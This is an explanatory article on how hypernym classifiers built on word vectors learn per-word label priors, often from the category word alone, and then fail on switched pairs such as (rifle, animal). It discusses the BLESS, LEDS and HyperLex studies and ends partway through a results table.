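# Shortcut learning in word-pair classifiers: why models that learn per-word label priors fail when words are paired differently

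## What are these classifiers asked to do, and what is a shortcut?

A word-pair classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a given relation holds between two words. Here the relation is that one word names a category containing the other, so the right answer is yes for (dog, animal) and no for (rifle, animal). Researchers in computational linguistics trained many such classifiers in the early and middle 2010s and reported high scores, but part of that success had little to do with comparing the words. If "animal" is a correct category in most of the training pairs that contain it, a model can accept every pair that ends in "animal", ignore the other word, and still do well on test pairs from the same source. A model that learns this shortcut will also wrongly accept (rifle, animal).

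In what follows, x is the candidate instance (dog) and y the candidate category (animal), and pairs appear in that order.

### The relation

Linguists call the word for the wider category a hypernym and the word for the narrower one a hyponym. *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the relation formally: A is a hyponym of B if everything that is an A is also a B. The relation goes only one way, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. It also usually passes along a chain: a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a dog is an animal. WordNet, a large database of English word senses, lists bass the singer under singer, musician, performer and person, and bass the instrument under musical instrument and device, but both chains end in the same few very general words. A few category words are therefore correct answers for a great many nouns.

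Software that answers questions or draws inferences from text needs this kind of knowledge. The fact that leukemia is a cancer, for example, helps a system answer questions about leukemia. In *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) give the example that "The cat ran across the road" entails "The animal ran across the road", but not the reverse. A program can get the direction right only if it can identify which word is the hyponym.

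WordNet covers 117,798 nouns, but extending it by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers looked for ways to find hypernyms in ordinary text. One early method searches for phrases like "animals such as dogs". It misses any pair whose two words never appear in the same sentence (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016, *Hypernyms under Siege*). Because of this limitation, researchers moved towards methods that describe each word separately and then compare the descriptions.

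### From words to vectors

The description is a word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. The idea behind it, the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. In the simplest version one goes through a large body of text and counts how often each other word appears within, say, four words of the target. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, print counts from Wikipedia for four words, of which these are four columns:

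| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For counts like these, it lies between 0 and 1. On the four columns above, cherry and strawberry have a cosine of about 0.97, while cherry and digital have a cosine of about 0.02. Cherry appears much more often than strawberry, but this doesn't affect the cosine because dividing by the lengths removes the effect of overall size.

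Real vectors are far longer. A count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, most of them zero, so researchers usually reweight the counts and often compress them. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, computed their vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, and two of their three types of vector had 500 numbers per word. However it is computed, a word's vector is fixed before the word is paired with another, so "dog" has the same vector in (dog, animal) as in (dog, weapon).

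Similarity alone does not show whether one word is a hypernym of another. When Weeds and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of cat by another similarity measure, dog came first at 0.32 and animal second at 0.29. Dog is not a hypernym of cat, and the score for cat and animal is the same in either order, so it does not indicate which word is the hypernym. Supervised classifiers were meant to solve this problem by learning from many true and false pairs which features of the vectors matter.

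### Three ways to present a pair

These classifiers take a single list of numbers as input, so the two vectors must first be combined into one. For example, the vector for x might be (2, 1) and the vector for y might be (3, 5).

- Joining them end to end gives (2, 1, 3, 5). The literature calls this concat.
- Subtracting x from y gives (1, 4), which goes by the name diff.
- Dropping x altogether leaves (3, 5), or y alone.

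Weeds and colleagues explain that the difference between the two words' vectors depends on the order of the words, as the relation does. A difference close to zero suggests similar nouns, and the signs of its entries might indicate which noun is more general. But a zero entry can mean that a context is equally common with both words or absent from both, and the classifier can't tell which. Concatenating the vectors avoids this problem because it keeps all the information. Weeds and colleagues also included y alone as a baseline, reasoning that if it did well, a model could pick out words that tend to be hypernyms without considering the other word. It did nearly as well as the full pair in many tests.

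The classifiers were mostly linear. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Training finds weights that give the right answer on as many labelled pairs as possible. The two common types, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, compute the total in the same way but choose the weights differently.

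### BLESS and LEDS

Two datasets come up again and again in this literature, and their construction matters because it fixes what a model can get away with.

Baroni and Lenci (2011) describe the BLESS dataset in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*. They started with 200 concrete nouns, half of them living things, in 17 classes such as birds, tools and vehicles. They gave each noun between 2 and 15 hypernyms, 6.7 on average, and words related to it in other ways. For instance, alligator has animal as a hypernym, lizard as a fellow member of its class and mouth as a part. They also paired the nouns with random words of roughly matching frequency. Because a random word could be related by chance, they had crowd workers check about 15,000 of these pairs and kept the roughly 12,000 that every rater judged unrelated.

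The full dataset has 26,554 pairs, of which 1,337 are hypernym pairs. To make a yes-or-no task on nouns, Levy and colleagues labeled these 1,337 true and 13,210 others false. The false pairs match a noun with one of its parts, a fellow member of its class or a random noun. The true pairs repeat many of their category words. In the portion that Shwartz and colleagues first used for testing, the 1,185 hypernym pairs have only 129 different words as y, or about nine pairs per word, and many of these words are general terms like animal and object.

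Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012) introduced LEDS in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, and some later papers call the dataset "Baroni 2012". They followed WordNet's hypernym chains upwards from the nouns in their text collection, for example from pope to spiritual leader to leader. They removed the 20 hypernyms with more than 180 hyponyms each, mostly very abstract nouns such as entity and quality. That left 9,734 pairs, which a manual check reduced to 1,385 true ones.

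Baroni and colleagues then made 1,385 false pairs from the same words. They reversed 33% of the true pairs, so that (pope, leader) became (leader, pope), and made the rest by shuffling words across pairs. They checked by hand that none of the false pairs was true by accident. Later papers tend to describe the false pairs as shuffled versions of the true ones, which leaves out the reversed pairs.

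### Keeping score

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor guide when true pairs are scarce. On the BLESS nouns a model that rejects everything is right 91% of the time and finds no hypernyms at all. Researchers therefore prefer measures that concentrate on the true pairs. The standard ones, which Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, sets out for students, are these:

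- Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true.
- Recall is the share of true pairs that the model accepts.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a test set contains 20 true pairs among many false ones, and a classifier accepts 25 pairs, 15 of them true. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

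Average precision suits models that give each pair a score instead of a yes or no. Evaluators rank the pairs from highest score to lowest, record the precision at each rank where a true pair appears, and average those values. If the top five pairs are true, false, true, true, false, and there are no other true pairs, the precision is 1/1 at rank one, 2/3 at rank three and 3/4 at rank four, so the average is about 0.81. A ranking that puts every true pair above every false one scores 1. Shwartz and colleagues often report average precision for only the top 100 pairs.

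### Per-word priors

The per-word prior is the share of positive labels among training pairs that have a given word in a given slot. If the training data contain 100 pairs with y = animal and 90 of them are labeled positive, the prior for animal as y is 0.90.

A rule that accepts every pair with y = animal, whatever x is, is right on 90% of test pairs with the same mix. On a second test set, where half of the pairs with y = animal are false, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. F1 falls less than accuracy, from 0.95 to 0.67, because the rule still accepts every true pair. Its recall therefore stays at 1, while its precision falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

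By contrast, a model that does compare x with y but gets one in ten pairs of each kind wrong scores 90% on both test sets. Its score on the first set does not distinguish it from the rule.

The simplest way a model can come to follow such a rule is to learn that a specific word in a specific slot predicts the label, which Levy and colleagues call lexical memorization. Their example is also y = animal. Weeds and colleagues had raised the same concern a year earlier: a system that has seen many pairs like (cat, animal) and (dog, animal) can guess that (rabbit, animal) is true and (animal, rabbit) is false, and beat chance without using anything in the vectors.

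How well this works on a dataset depends on the false pairs. In BLESS, the false pairs join alligator, for example, to lizard, mouth or an unrelated noun. Category words should therefore seldom appear as y except in true pairs, so their priors will be high. The x words are much less useful because each of the 200 nouns has both true and false pairs. In the version that Levy and colleagues used, only about 9% of a noun's pairs are true on average.

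LEDS looks somewhat safer because shuffling also puts leader and animal into false pairs, but the third of its false pairs that are reversed weaken this protection. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that shuffling left each word in its slot and that no word serves as both instance and category (a simplification, since leader itself probably does). A rule that accepts any pair with a category word as y would then accept all 1,385 true pairs and about 928 shuffled ones, and would correctly reject about 457 reversed ones. That gives an F1 of roughly 0.75 on a dataset with equal numbers of true and false pairs, without using x.

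### Shortcuts and shifts

A rule of this kind is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when a correlation in that data no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also uses the term for image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. A shortcut fails relative to what people wanted the model to learn, since a rule like accepting every pair with "animal" fits the training data well.

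Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, exposes shortcuts. For the cow classifier, the shift might be a photograph taken on a beach, with scenery that was rare or missing in training. With word pairs, the shift can be much smaller. Swapping the categories of two true pairs, (dog, animal) and (rifle, weapon), gives (dog, weapon) and (rifle, animal), which are both false. The pairing has changed, but the same four words appear equally often, in the same slots and with the same vectors.

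The distribution of pairs can change while the distributions of x words and y words stay the same. Whether a particular pair is true also stays the same, so (rifle, animal) is false under both distributions of pairs. But the probability that a pair is true given that its y is "animal" changes, and the shortcut relies on that probability. A model that uses only y has to give (rifle, animal) the same answer as (dog, animal).

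## How did researchers notice that one word of the pair was nearly enough?

The clearest early sign came from a control experiment. Weeds and colleagues replaced the word vectors with random numbers to check whether their classifiers needed the vectors, and accuracy hardly fell.

### Random numbers instead of word vectors

The real vectors described the grammatical contexts in which each noun occurs in Wikipedia. In the control, each noun had a list of 1,000 random numbers instead. These lists held no information about meaning, so the one for dog was no closer to the one for cat than to the one for rifle.

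Weeds and colleagues built 1,976 pairs from BLESS. Half were true pairs, which matched each noun with 80% of its hypernyms. For the false pairs, they reversed the remaining hypernym pairs and added equal numbers of pairs that matched a noun with a fellow class member, a part or a random noun. For example, (robin, animal) could be a true pair and (bird, robin) a false one. They split the pairs at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

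The linear classifiers reached over 95% accuracy with the real vectors, and the results with random vectors were not significantly different. The classifiers could therefore reach similar accuracy without any information about what the words mean.

Weeds and colleagues then removed every training pair that shared a word with the test set. With random vectors, accuracy was now at most 52%, about chance, across all their datasets and classifiers. The best classifier still reached 75% on the BLESS pairs with real vectors.

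So real vectors help with new words, but much less than the original 95% suggested. The fall from 95% to 75% may overstate the role of memorised words, because the removal also left less training data. If robin is in the test set, for example, every training pair with robin or any of its test partners must be removed, and in a dataset as small as BLESS that takes out most of what a classifier could learn about birds. The random-vector result doesn't have this problem because it came from before the removal.

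### Why a random vector works as a name tag

A linear classifier can reach 95% accuracy with random numbers because, to store per-word priors, it only needs a way to give each word its own score.

The simplest way to represent a word is a one-hot vector, which has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 in the others. The weight at the position for "animal" is then the score for "animal", and training can raise it without changing any other word's score. Any two different one-hot vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0.

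Long random vectors are typically close to perpendicular. If their entries average zero, two vectors of 1,000 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. Sahlgren's *Random Indexing of Linguistic Units for Vector-Based Semantic Analysis* describes a technique that relies on this to use random vectors as labels for words or documents. It works because a space with many dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

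Suppose every random vector has length 1, and the classifier uses the vector for "animal" as its weights. The score for "animal" is then exactly 1, and the score for any other word is close to 0. Adding the vector for "weapon" to the weights gives "weapon" a high score too. The small overlaps between vectors add up as more words are included, but training can correct for them. With 1,000 weights, it can fit the scores of up to 1,000 words exactly, because each word adds one equation and random vectors make these equations independent. The weights then work as a lookup table from words to scores.

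A word that was missing from training has no entry in the table. Its random vector overlaps with the weights only by chance, so its score is noise. This is why accuracy fell to about 50% when the test words were new.

Real word vectors also differ from one word to the next, so a classifier can use them just to identify each word. A high score with real vectors doesn't show whether the classifier used them this way or used the information they contain about the words' meanings.

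### The same drop in a second study

Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014) reported a similar effect at the same conference, in *Inclusive yet Selective*. Their classifiers assigned each BLESS pair one of four labels: hypernym, fellow class member, part, or none. Always answering "none" was right 46% of the time.

When the same words could appear in training and test pairs, a classifier given the two words' vectors joined end to end scored 98%, and one given the vectors' difference, along with the squares of its entries, scored 90%. Roller and colleagues then held out one of the 200 BLESS nouns at a time, trained on the other 199, and dropped any training pair whose second word appeared in the test pairs. The first classifier's score fell to 76%, and the second's fell only to 84%.

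Roller and colleagues took this to mean that the classifier with joined vectors was memorising. The two methods also swapped rank, so anyone who relied on the easier test would have chosen the method that did worse on new words.

### A dataset that uses each word once per slot

Removing pairs from BLESS leaves little training data, so Weeds and colleagues also built a set of 2,564 pairs from WordNet. They started from 7,613 nouns that are reasonably common and have one dominant meaning, and allowed each word to appear at most once as x and at most once as y. If "mammal" is the y of a test pair, no training pair has "mammal" as y, so a classifier can't learn a prior for "mammal" in that slot.

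Half of the pairs are true. A quarter are reversed, like (mammal, cat), and a quarter join two members of the same class, like (cat, dog). These are the accuracies on both datasets, with no shared words between training and test pairs on BLESS:

| Method | BLESS pairs | WordNet pairs |
|---|---|---|
| y alone | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Difference of the two vectors | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Vectors joined end to end | 0.68 | 0.74 |
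| Accept if y has more contexts than x | 0.56 | 0.70 |

On BLESS, the classifier given only y did as well as any other. On WordNet, adding x raised the score by about six points. The rule in the last row needs no training and only counts the different contexts in which each word occurs. On WordNet, it did about as well as the trained classifier given only y.

Weeds and colleagues suggested that general words share features whatever their topic, and that the classifier given only y learns these features. They found this encouraging, because it meant the classifiers had learned something that carries over to new words.

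But none of the false WordNet pairs joins a word to the wrong category, as (rifle, animal) does. In each, either y is the narrower word or the two words are about equally general. A model that recognises general words but ignores whether x belongs under y therefore loses little accuracy on this test. The false BLESS pairs also rarely join a word to the wrong category, since a random noun is seldom a category word.

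### A classifier that receives only the identity of y

Levy and colleagues noted that Weeds and colleagues had left open what a classifier learns if it doesn't capture a relation between x and y. Their own study covered many more combinations. They used three definitions of context: the five words on each side, the two words on each side with their positions marked, and the words with a grammatical link to the target. They made vectors in three ways for each definition, which gave nine types. They trained linear and quadratic classifiers on four inputs: the joined vectors, their difference, x alone and y alone.

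They also used five datasets. Besides BLESS and LEDS, these were:

- Kotlerman, in which people judged by hand whether one noun implies another with similar contexts.
- Turney, which draws on 79 kinds of relation between words and includes pairs like (coat, warmth).
- Levy 2014, which comes from statements in medical texts, and which Levy and colleagues considered the most realistic of the five.

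These three include other kinds of inference as well as hypernymy.

For the memorisation experiment, the researchers split each dataset at random into 70% of the pairs for training, 5% for tuning and 25% for testing. They first gave a classifier only a one-hot vector for y, so it could learn only a score for each y. They then added the context vectors and trained again.

The table gives the F1 of both versions and of accepting every pair. If a share p of the pairs are true, accepting every pair has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

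| Dataset | Share of true pairs | Accept every pair | Identity of y | Identity of y plus contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 9% | 0.168 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| LEDS | 50% | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Turney | 54% | 0.704 | 0.644 | 0.747 |
| Kotlerman | 30% | 0.461 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| Levy 2014 | 7% | 0.140 | 0.302 | 0.370 |

On BLESS, a classifier given only the identity of y scored 0.960, and context vectors did not improve the score. BLESS repeats its category words often enough for the classifier to learn each one.

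Levy and colleagues pointed out that contexts added less than 10 points on the three largest datasets, and concluded that much of the classifiers' success came from memorising words. I would give this conclusion less weight outside BLESS. On Levy 2014, the identity of y helps, though the scores are low. On the other three datasets, using y alone scores below accepting every pair. It may still be useful there, because a cautious classifier can do better than chance despite a low F1. The small gain on Kotlerman is weak evidence of successful memorising, because both versions score below 0.461.

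### Splitting the vocabulary

To rule out memorised words, Levy and colleagues used a lexical split. They randomly assigned each word in a dataset to a training group or a test group. They then put pairs of training words in the training set and pairs of test words in the test set, and discarded pairs with one word from each group.

For example, if dog and animal are training words and rifle and weapon are test words, then (dog, animal) is a training pair, (rifle, weapon) is a test pair, and (rifle, animal) is discarded because it mixes the two sets. Discarding mixed pairs removed about half of each dataset, and researchers have since disputed whether the split is a fair test.

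Levy and colleagues compared the best supervised method on each dataset with the best classifier that used y alone. They also tried plain cosine similarity, which accepts a pair if the vectors of x and y are similar enough. This method learns nothing from the labels except where to put the threshold. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Best supervised method | y alone | Cosine similarity | Accept every pair |
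|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.17 |
| LEDS | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.67 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.70 |
| Kotlerman | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.46 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.14 |

The last column again uses the proportions of true and false pairs in the full datasets. The split changed these proportions only slightly, judging by the ratios in *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?* (Sanchez Carmona and Riedel, 2017).

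On BLESS, the best score fell from 0.960 to 0.665 when the test words had not appeared in training. On every dataset except LEDS, a classifier given only y scored within five points of the best method. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers use little of the information in x.

Two methods can also get similar scores because neither has learned much. On the Turney and Kotlerman datasets, no trained classifier beat the rule of accepting every pair. Even cosine similarity's win on Kotlerman may mean little, since its score of 0.461 is exactly what accepting every pair gives on the full dataset. The tuned threshold may have been so low that nearly every pair passed.

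Sanchez Carmona and Riedel raised this problem about the field in general. Several papers had reported F1 scores in the high 60s on balanced datasets, where labelling every pair as true already gives about 66%. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel trained classifiers on small balanced samples that shared no words with the test set, and measured accuracy on test sets in which half the pairs were true. Accuracy was 81% on LEDS and 64% on BLESS, but only 52% to 54% on the other three datasets. They thought badly placed thresholds might partly explain the low accuracy, because the classifiers ranked pairs somewhat better than these figures suggest.

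The evidence that y is nearly enough therefore comes mainly from BLESS. On that dataset, a classifier given only y scored 0.637 on new words, compared with 0.17 for accepting every pair, and adding x raised the score by less than three points. The results on Levy 2014 also support this, but the scores are much lower.

### Why y is of little use on LEDS

On LEDS, y alone scored 0.663, slightly below the 0.667 from accepting every pair. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, note that the false pairs in LEDS use the same words as the true ones. If false pairs were made only by shuffling the true ones, a category word's prior would be about 0.5, and knowing y wouldn't help.

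The reversed pairs that Baroni and colleagues included leave some information in y, enough for an F1 of roughly 0.75 by the earlier estimate, but the classifiers given only y scored lower. Their F1 also doesn't show how much they learned. On balanced data, a classifier that accepts every pair has an F1 of about 0.66 with 50% accuracy, and one that makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives can have the same F1 with 66% accuracy.

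LEDS is also the one dataset where x made a large difference, about 11 points. The best method could have gained this without comparing the two words. Its score of 0.774 is not far above the 0.75 that spotting reversed pairs would give, and x helps with that too, since a category word in the x slot suggests a reversed pair. Cosine similarity, which does compare the words, did slightly better, at 0.788. Shuffling mostly produces unrelated words, like rifle and animal, which tend to have dissimilar vectors.

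### Later checks

Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, noticed a flaw in Levy and colleagues' lexical split. The tuning pairs came from the training portion, so they shared words with the training pairs. Tuning on them could favour settings that reward memorising and then do badly on new words, which would make the supervised methods look worse than they are.

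Vu and Shwartz gave the tuning pairs their own vocabulary and asked the classifiers to name the relation instead of answering yes or no. On BLESS with new words, their best linear classifier scored 0.699 with y alone and 0.706 with both words, so the flaw doesn't explain why x added so little.

Vu and Shwartz also tested ROOT09, a dataset whose makers included switched pairs among the false ones so that classifiers would need x. On a random split, non-linear classifiers scored 0.661 with y alone and 0.873 with both words. Linear classifiers scored 0.685 with y alone and 0.659 with both words, and they benefited from x only when Vu and Shwartz added features that multiply the two vectors together.

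These experiments all compare separately trained models, so they can't show how a classifier with both words reaches its answers. It might use x and get different pairs right than a one-word classifier does. Levy and colleagues tested this directly by giving such classifiers mismatched pairs and measuring the match error, the share they wrongly accepted.

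## What happens when the same words are paired differently at test time?

Levy and colleagues made their mismatched pairs by joining every x from the true pairs in the test set to every y, then removing the combinations that were already true pairs. Suppose the true pairs are (dog, animal), (rifle, weapon) and (apple, fruit). Joining each x to each y gives nine combinations, and removing the three true pairs leaves six mismatched ones, including (rifle, animal) and (dog, fruit). The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the test set, so they tested their classifiers on a sample.

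Each mismatched pair still has an instance word in the x slot and a category word in the y slot, but the instance doesn't belong to that category. A classifier that compares the two words should accept most true pairs and few mismatched ones, while one that responds only to whether y looks like a category will accept both at similar rates.

### Match error and recall

A low match error means little on its own, because a classifier that rejects everything has a match error of 0. Levy and colleagues therefore compared it with the same classifier's recall. They plotted one against the other for all their combinations of vectors, inputs and classifiers on all five datasets. The points lay close to this line:

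match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs thus typically accepted about 75% of the mismatched ones.

These tests used the lexical split, so no test word had appeared in training. Memorising individual words therefore can't explain why the classifiers would accept (banana, animal). The vectors of category words must share some feature that the classifiers use.

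Levy and colleagues assumed that all the mismatched pairs were false. A few are probably true, since no dataset lists every hypernym of every noun, but this can't account for the result. A classifier that accepted 80% of true pairs and no false ones would reach a match error of 0.75 only if about 94% of the mismatched pairs were true.

Guessing is a more serious alternative explanation, because it also produces a slope near 1. A classifier that accepts 60% of pairs at random has a recall of 0.6 and a match error of 0.6. On the Turney and Kotlerman datasets, no trained classifier beat the rule of accepting every pair, so those results are weak evidence that the classifiers learned to recognise categories, and BLESS is a better test.

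The slope is slightly below 1. The classifiers may have used x a little, but crossing the words also changes how often each category appears, and that alone can lower the match error. Suppose ten x words have one true pair each, six with "animal" and the other four with four different categories. Of the 40 mismatched pairs, 4 end in "animal" and 9 end in each of the other categories. A rule that accepts only "animal" never uses x, yet it has a recall of 0.6 and a match error of 0.1.

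The slope fell to 0.618 when Levy and colleagues used classifiers whose score includes the similarity between x and y. These classifiers would still accept about half of the mismatched pairs at a recall of 0.8.

### Switched pairs made from training words

Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016), in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, ran a similar test on a different kind of classifier, in which the test words could also be training words. Their system, ROOT9, doesn't take whole word vectors as input. It describes a pair with nine numbers:

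- the frequency of each word (two numbers)
- the entropy of each word's contexts, which is higher when the contexts are more varied (two)
- the average frequency of the 1,000 contexts most closely associated with each word (two)
- the average entropy of those 1,000 contexts (two)
- the overlap between the two words' top 1,000 contexts, with more weight on contexts that rank high for both (one)

Only the overlap depends on both words. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, uses the nine numbers to label the pair as a hypernym pair, two members of the same class, or a random pair. Its F1 was 90.7% on 9,600 pairs from BLESS and two other datasets.

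Santus and colleagues then randomly switched words among the 3,200 hypernym pairs, so that (car, vehicle) might become (car, mammal). ROOT9 labelled many of the switched pairs as hypernym pairs, and the share reached 100% when their words were exactly those it had seen in true hypernym pairs during training. In *ROOT13*, Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) report the same effect in an earlier version of the system, with pairs such as (dog, vehicle) and (car, animal). Training on switched pairs reduced the effect in both versions.

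The 100% is the highest rate observed, under the conditions that most favour memorising. It is still striking because ROOT9 could have compared the words. A decision tree can combine features, for example by accepting a general y only if the overlap is large, but fitting ROOT9's training data required little comparison of this kind.

Nine numbers can be enough for a classifier to memorise words. Each word contributes the same four numbers whenever it appears in the same slot, and few words will share all four, so together they can identify a word. Santus and colleagues' comparison of a random forest with logistic regression supports this. On hypernym pairs from BLESS, which repeats its category words, the random forest had an F1 of 94.6% and logistic regression 65.5%, with the same nine features. On the WordNet pairs of Weeds and colleagues, where each word appears at most once per slot,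 the two scored 69.8% and 68.8%. The forest's large advantage thus almost disappeared when there were no repeated words to learn. Santus and colleagues suggest that random forests are better at learning facts about individual words, even from few features.

### Adding 139 switched pairs to BLESS

The tests so far kept the switched pairs in a separate set. Shwartz and colleagues mixed them into an ordinary test set to see how this would affect a classifier with a nearly perfect score.

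A logistic regression on joined word vectors was trained on 90% of the data to separate BLESS hypernym pairs from random noun pairs, then tested on the other 10%. Average precision over the top 100 test pairs was 0.995, so nearly all of them were true hypernym pairs.

For each hypernym pair (x, y) in the test set, Shwartz and colleagues then paired x with the y of another hypernym pair, provided BLESS did not already contain the new pair. This gave 139 new false pairs, including (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The classifier labeled 121 of them (87%) as hypernyms, and its average precision fell to 0.575.

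This is close to what the classifier would score if it could not tell switched pairs from true ones. The sizes of BLESS and its larger portion suggest that the test set had roughly 140 to 150 true pairs, about as many as the switched pairs. If the classifier ranked both groups above everything else, but mixed in random order, about half of the top 100 would be true and average precision would be a little above 0.5.

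The size of the drop in average precision depends on how many switched pairs the researchers added. With 14 switched pairs instead of 139, true pairs would make up about 91% of the two groups combined, and average precision would stay high even if the classifier ranked them at random. The share of switched pairs that the classifier accepts doesn't depend on their number in this way, so the 87% acceptance rate is a better measure of the fault than the fall to 0.575.

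However, the 87% may be slightly too high. The accepted pairs tended to have general words as y, such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle". WordNet places both animals and artefacts under "object", so a pair like (salmon, object) could be missing from BLESS and still be true. Pairs with "animal" or "vehicle", such as (rifle, animal), are plainly false, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### Why did the unsupervised measure seem to improve?

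Shwartz and colleagues ran the same test on a measure that isn't trained on labelled pairs. It multiplies the cosine of the two word vectors by the share of x's total context weight that falls on contexts y also has, then takes the square root. If the cosine is 0.25 and the share is 0.64, for example, the score is 0.4. A pair like (rifle, animal) should score low because the two words have few contexts in common.

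On the original test set, this measure did worse than the classifier, with an average precision of 0.818. With the switched pairs added, it scored 0.882.

That rise needs an explanation, because adding false pairs can't improve a ranking. The old pairs keep their scores, so a new false pair can only push true pairs down or leave them where they were, and the precision at each true pair can only fall or stay the same.

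One possible cause is the cut-off at 100. Craswell and Robertson (2018), in *Average Precision at n*, note that there are several ways to normalise the measure when only the top n items count. A small example with a cut-off of four shows why this matters. There are two true pairs, and the ranking is true, false, false, true. The precision at the true pairs is 1/1 and 2/4, which adds up to 1.5. Now a new false pair enters at rank two and pushes the second true pair down to rank five, beyond the cut-off. The sum falls to 1, but what happens to the average depends on the number that divides it:

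| Divide the sum by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The number of true pairs in the top four | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Four, the length of the list | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Four or the number of true pairs in the whole set, whichever is smaller | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first method gives a higher score after the change because it drops the true pair with the lowest precision from the average. The other two, which are Craswell and Robertson's examples, can't raise the score. Software differs on such points. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared libraries that evaluate recommendations and found that they agreed on precision and recall but gave different values for mean average precision.

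Shwartz and colleagues don't state which method they used. The first method would allow a rise, though ordering pairs with equal scores differently could also have contributed. The result is best read as showing no drop, but even that is somewhat uncertain because, as the example shows, the first method can give a worse ranking a higher score. Counting the switched pairs in the measure's top 100 would settle the matter.

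This detail has little effect on the comparison with the classifier. A measure that used only y would have ranked (rifle, animal) and (dog, animal) equally, and would probably have shown a large drop like the classifier's.

### People and regression models on (plant, animal)

The false pairs in these experiments were all artificial, but the same problem appears in pairs that people rated individually. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked native English speakers to rate from 0 to 10 the degree to which one thing is a type of another. At least ten people rated each of the 2,616 pairs.

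Vulić and colleagues then trained two linear regression models to predict the ratings from the joined vectors of the two words. One used ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors on the training pairs. The other used ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. These are some of the ratings and predictions:

| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (mammal, animal) | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
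| (rib, animal) | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| (plant, animal) | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| (fungus, plant) | 4.75 | 7.94 | 7.51 |
| (foot, plant) | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |
| (animal, mammal) | 1.25 | 6.61 | 4.99 |

People gave (plant, animal) almost the lowest possible rating, while the models predicted about 7. Human ratings for the three pairs ending in "animal" span nearly ten points, but the least-squares predictions span only 0.20 and the ridge predictions 0.35. Changing the first word from "mammal" to "rib" barely changes either model's prediction.

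Ridge regression distinguishes somewhat between (fungus, plant) and (foot, plant), so its predictions don't depend on y alone. It could still be scoring each word separately, because "foot" may look less like an instance word than "fungus". The next section gives the algebra.

Vulić and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate the effect, so the table doesn't show how often it occurs. They also point out that the effect helps the models on a random split of the data. Rating pairs that end in "animal" highly gives (plant, animal) a 7, but it also improves the overall score because many such pairs in the test set really do have high ratings.

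### Random pairs

Switched pairs are a demanding test because each contains a category word in the right slot. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, instead used random word pairs to test whether a classifier could pick out related words in open text.

The experiments used nine relations and represented each word pair by the difference between its two word vectors. When the task was only to identify which of the nine relations a pair had, a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 for hypernyms, 0.97 for wholes and their parts, and 0.98 for objects and actions. But every test pair had one of the nine relations, so the classifier never had to recognise that two words were unrelated.

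For the harder test, Vylomova and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation on two thirds of the data, without any unrelated pairs. Each classifier also needed negative examples, which presumably came from the other eight relations. The researchers tested the classifiers on the remaining third plus an equal number of random pairs. They made the random pairs by sampling words in proportion to their frequency in Wikipedia, forming all the combinations, and drawing pairs from those.

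A random pair can be related by chance, so the researchers labelled by hand every random pair that at least one classifier had accepted. Labelling all of them would have cost too much. The recall figures therefore ignore any related random pairs that all the classifiers missed. These are the results for six of the relations:

| Relation | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | dog, animal | 0.95 | 0.92 |
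| Whole and part | airplane, cockpit | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Object and action | coat, zip | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Collective noun | army, ants | 0.43 | 0.74 |
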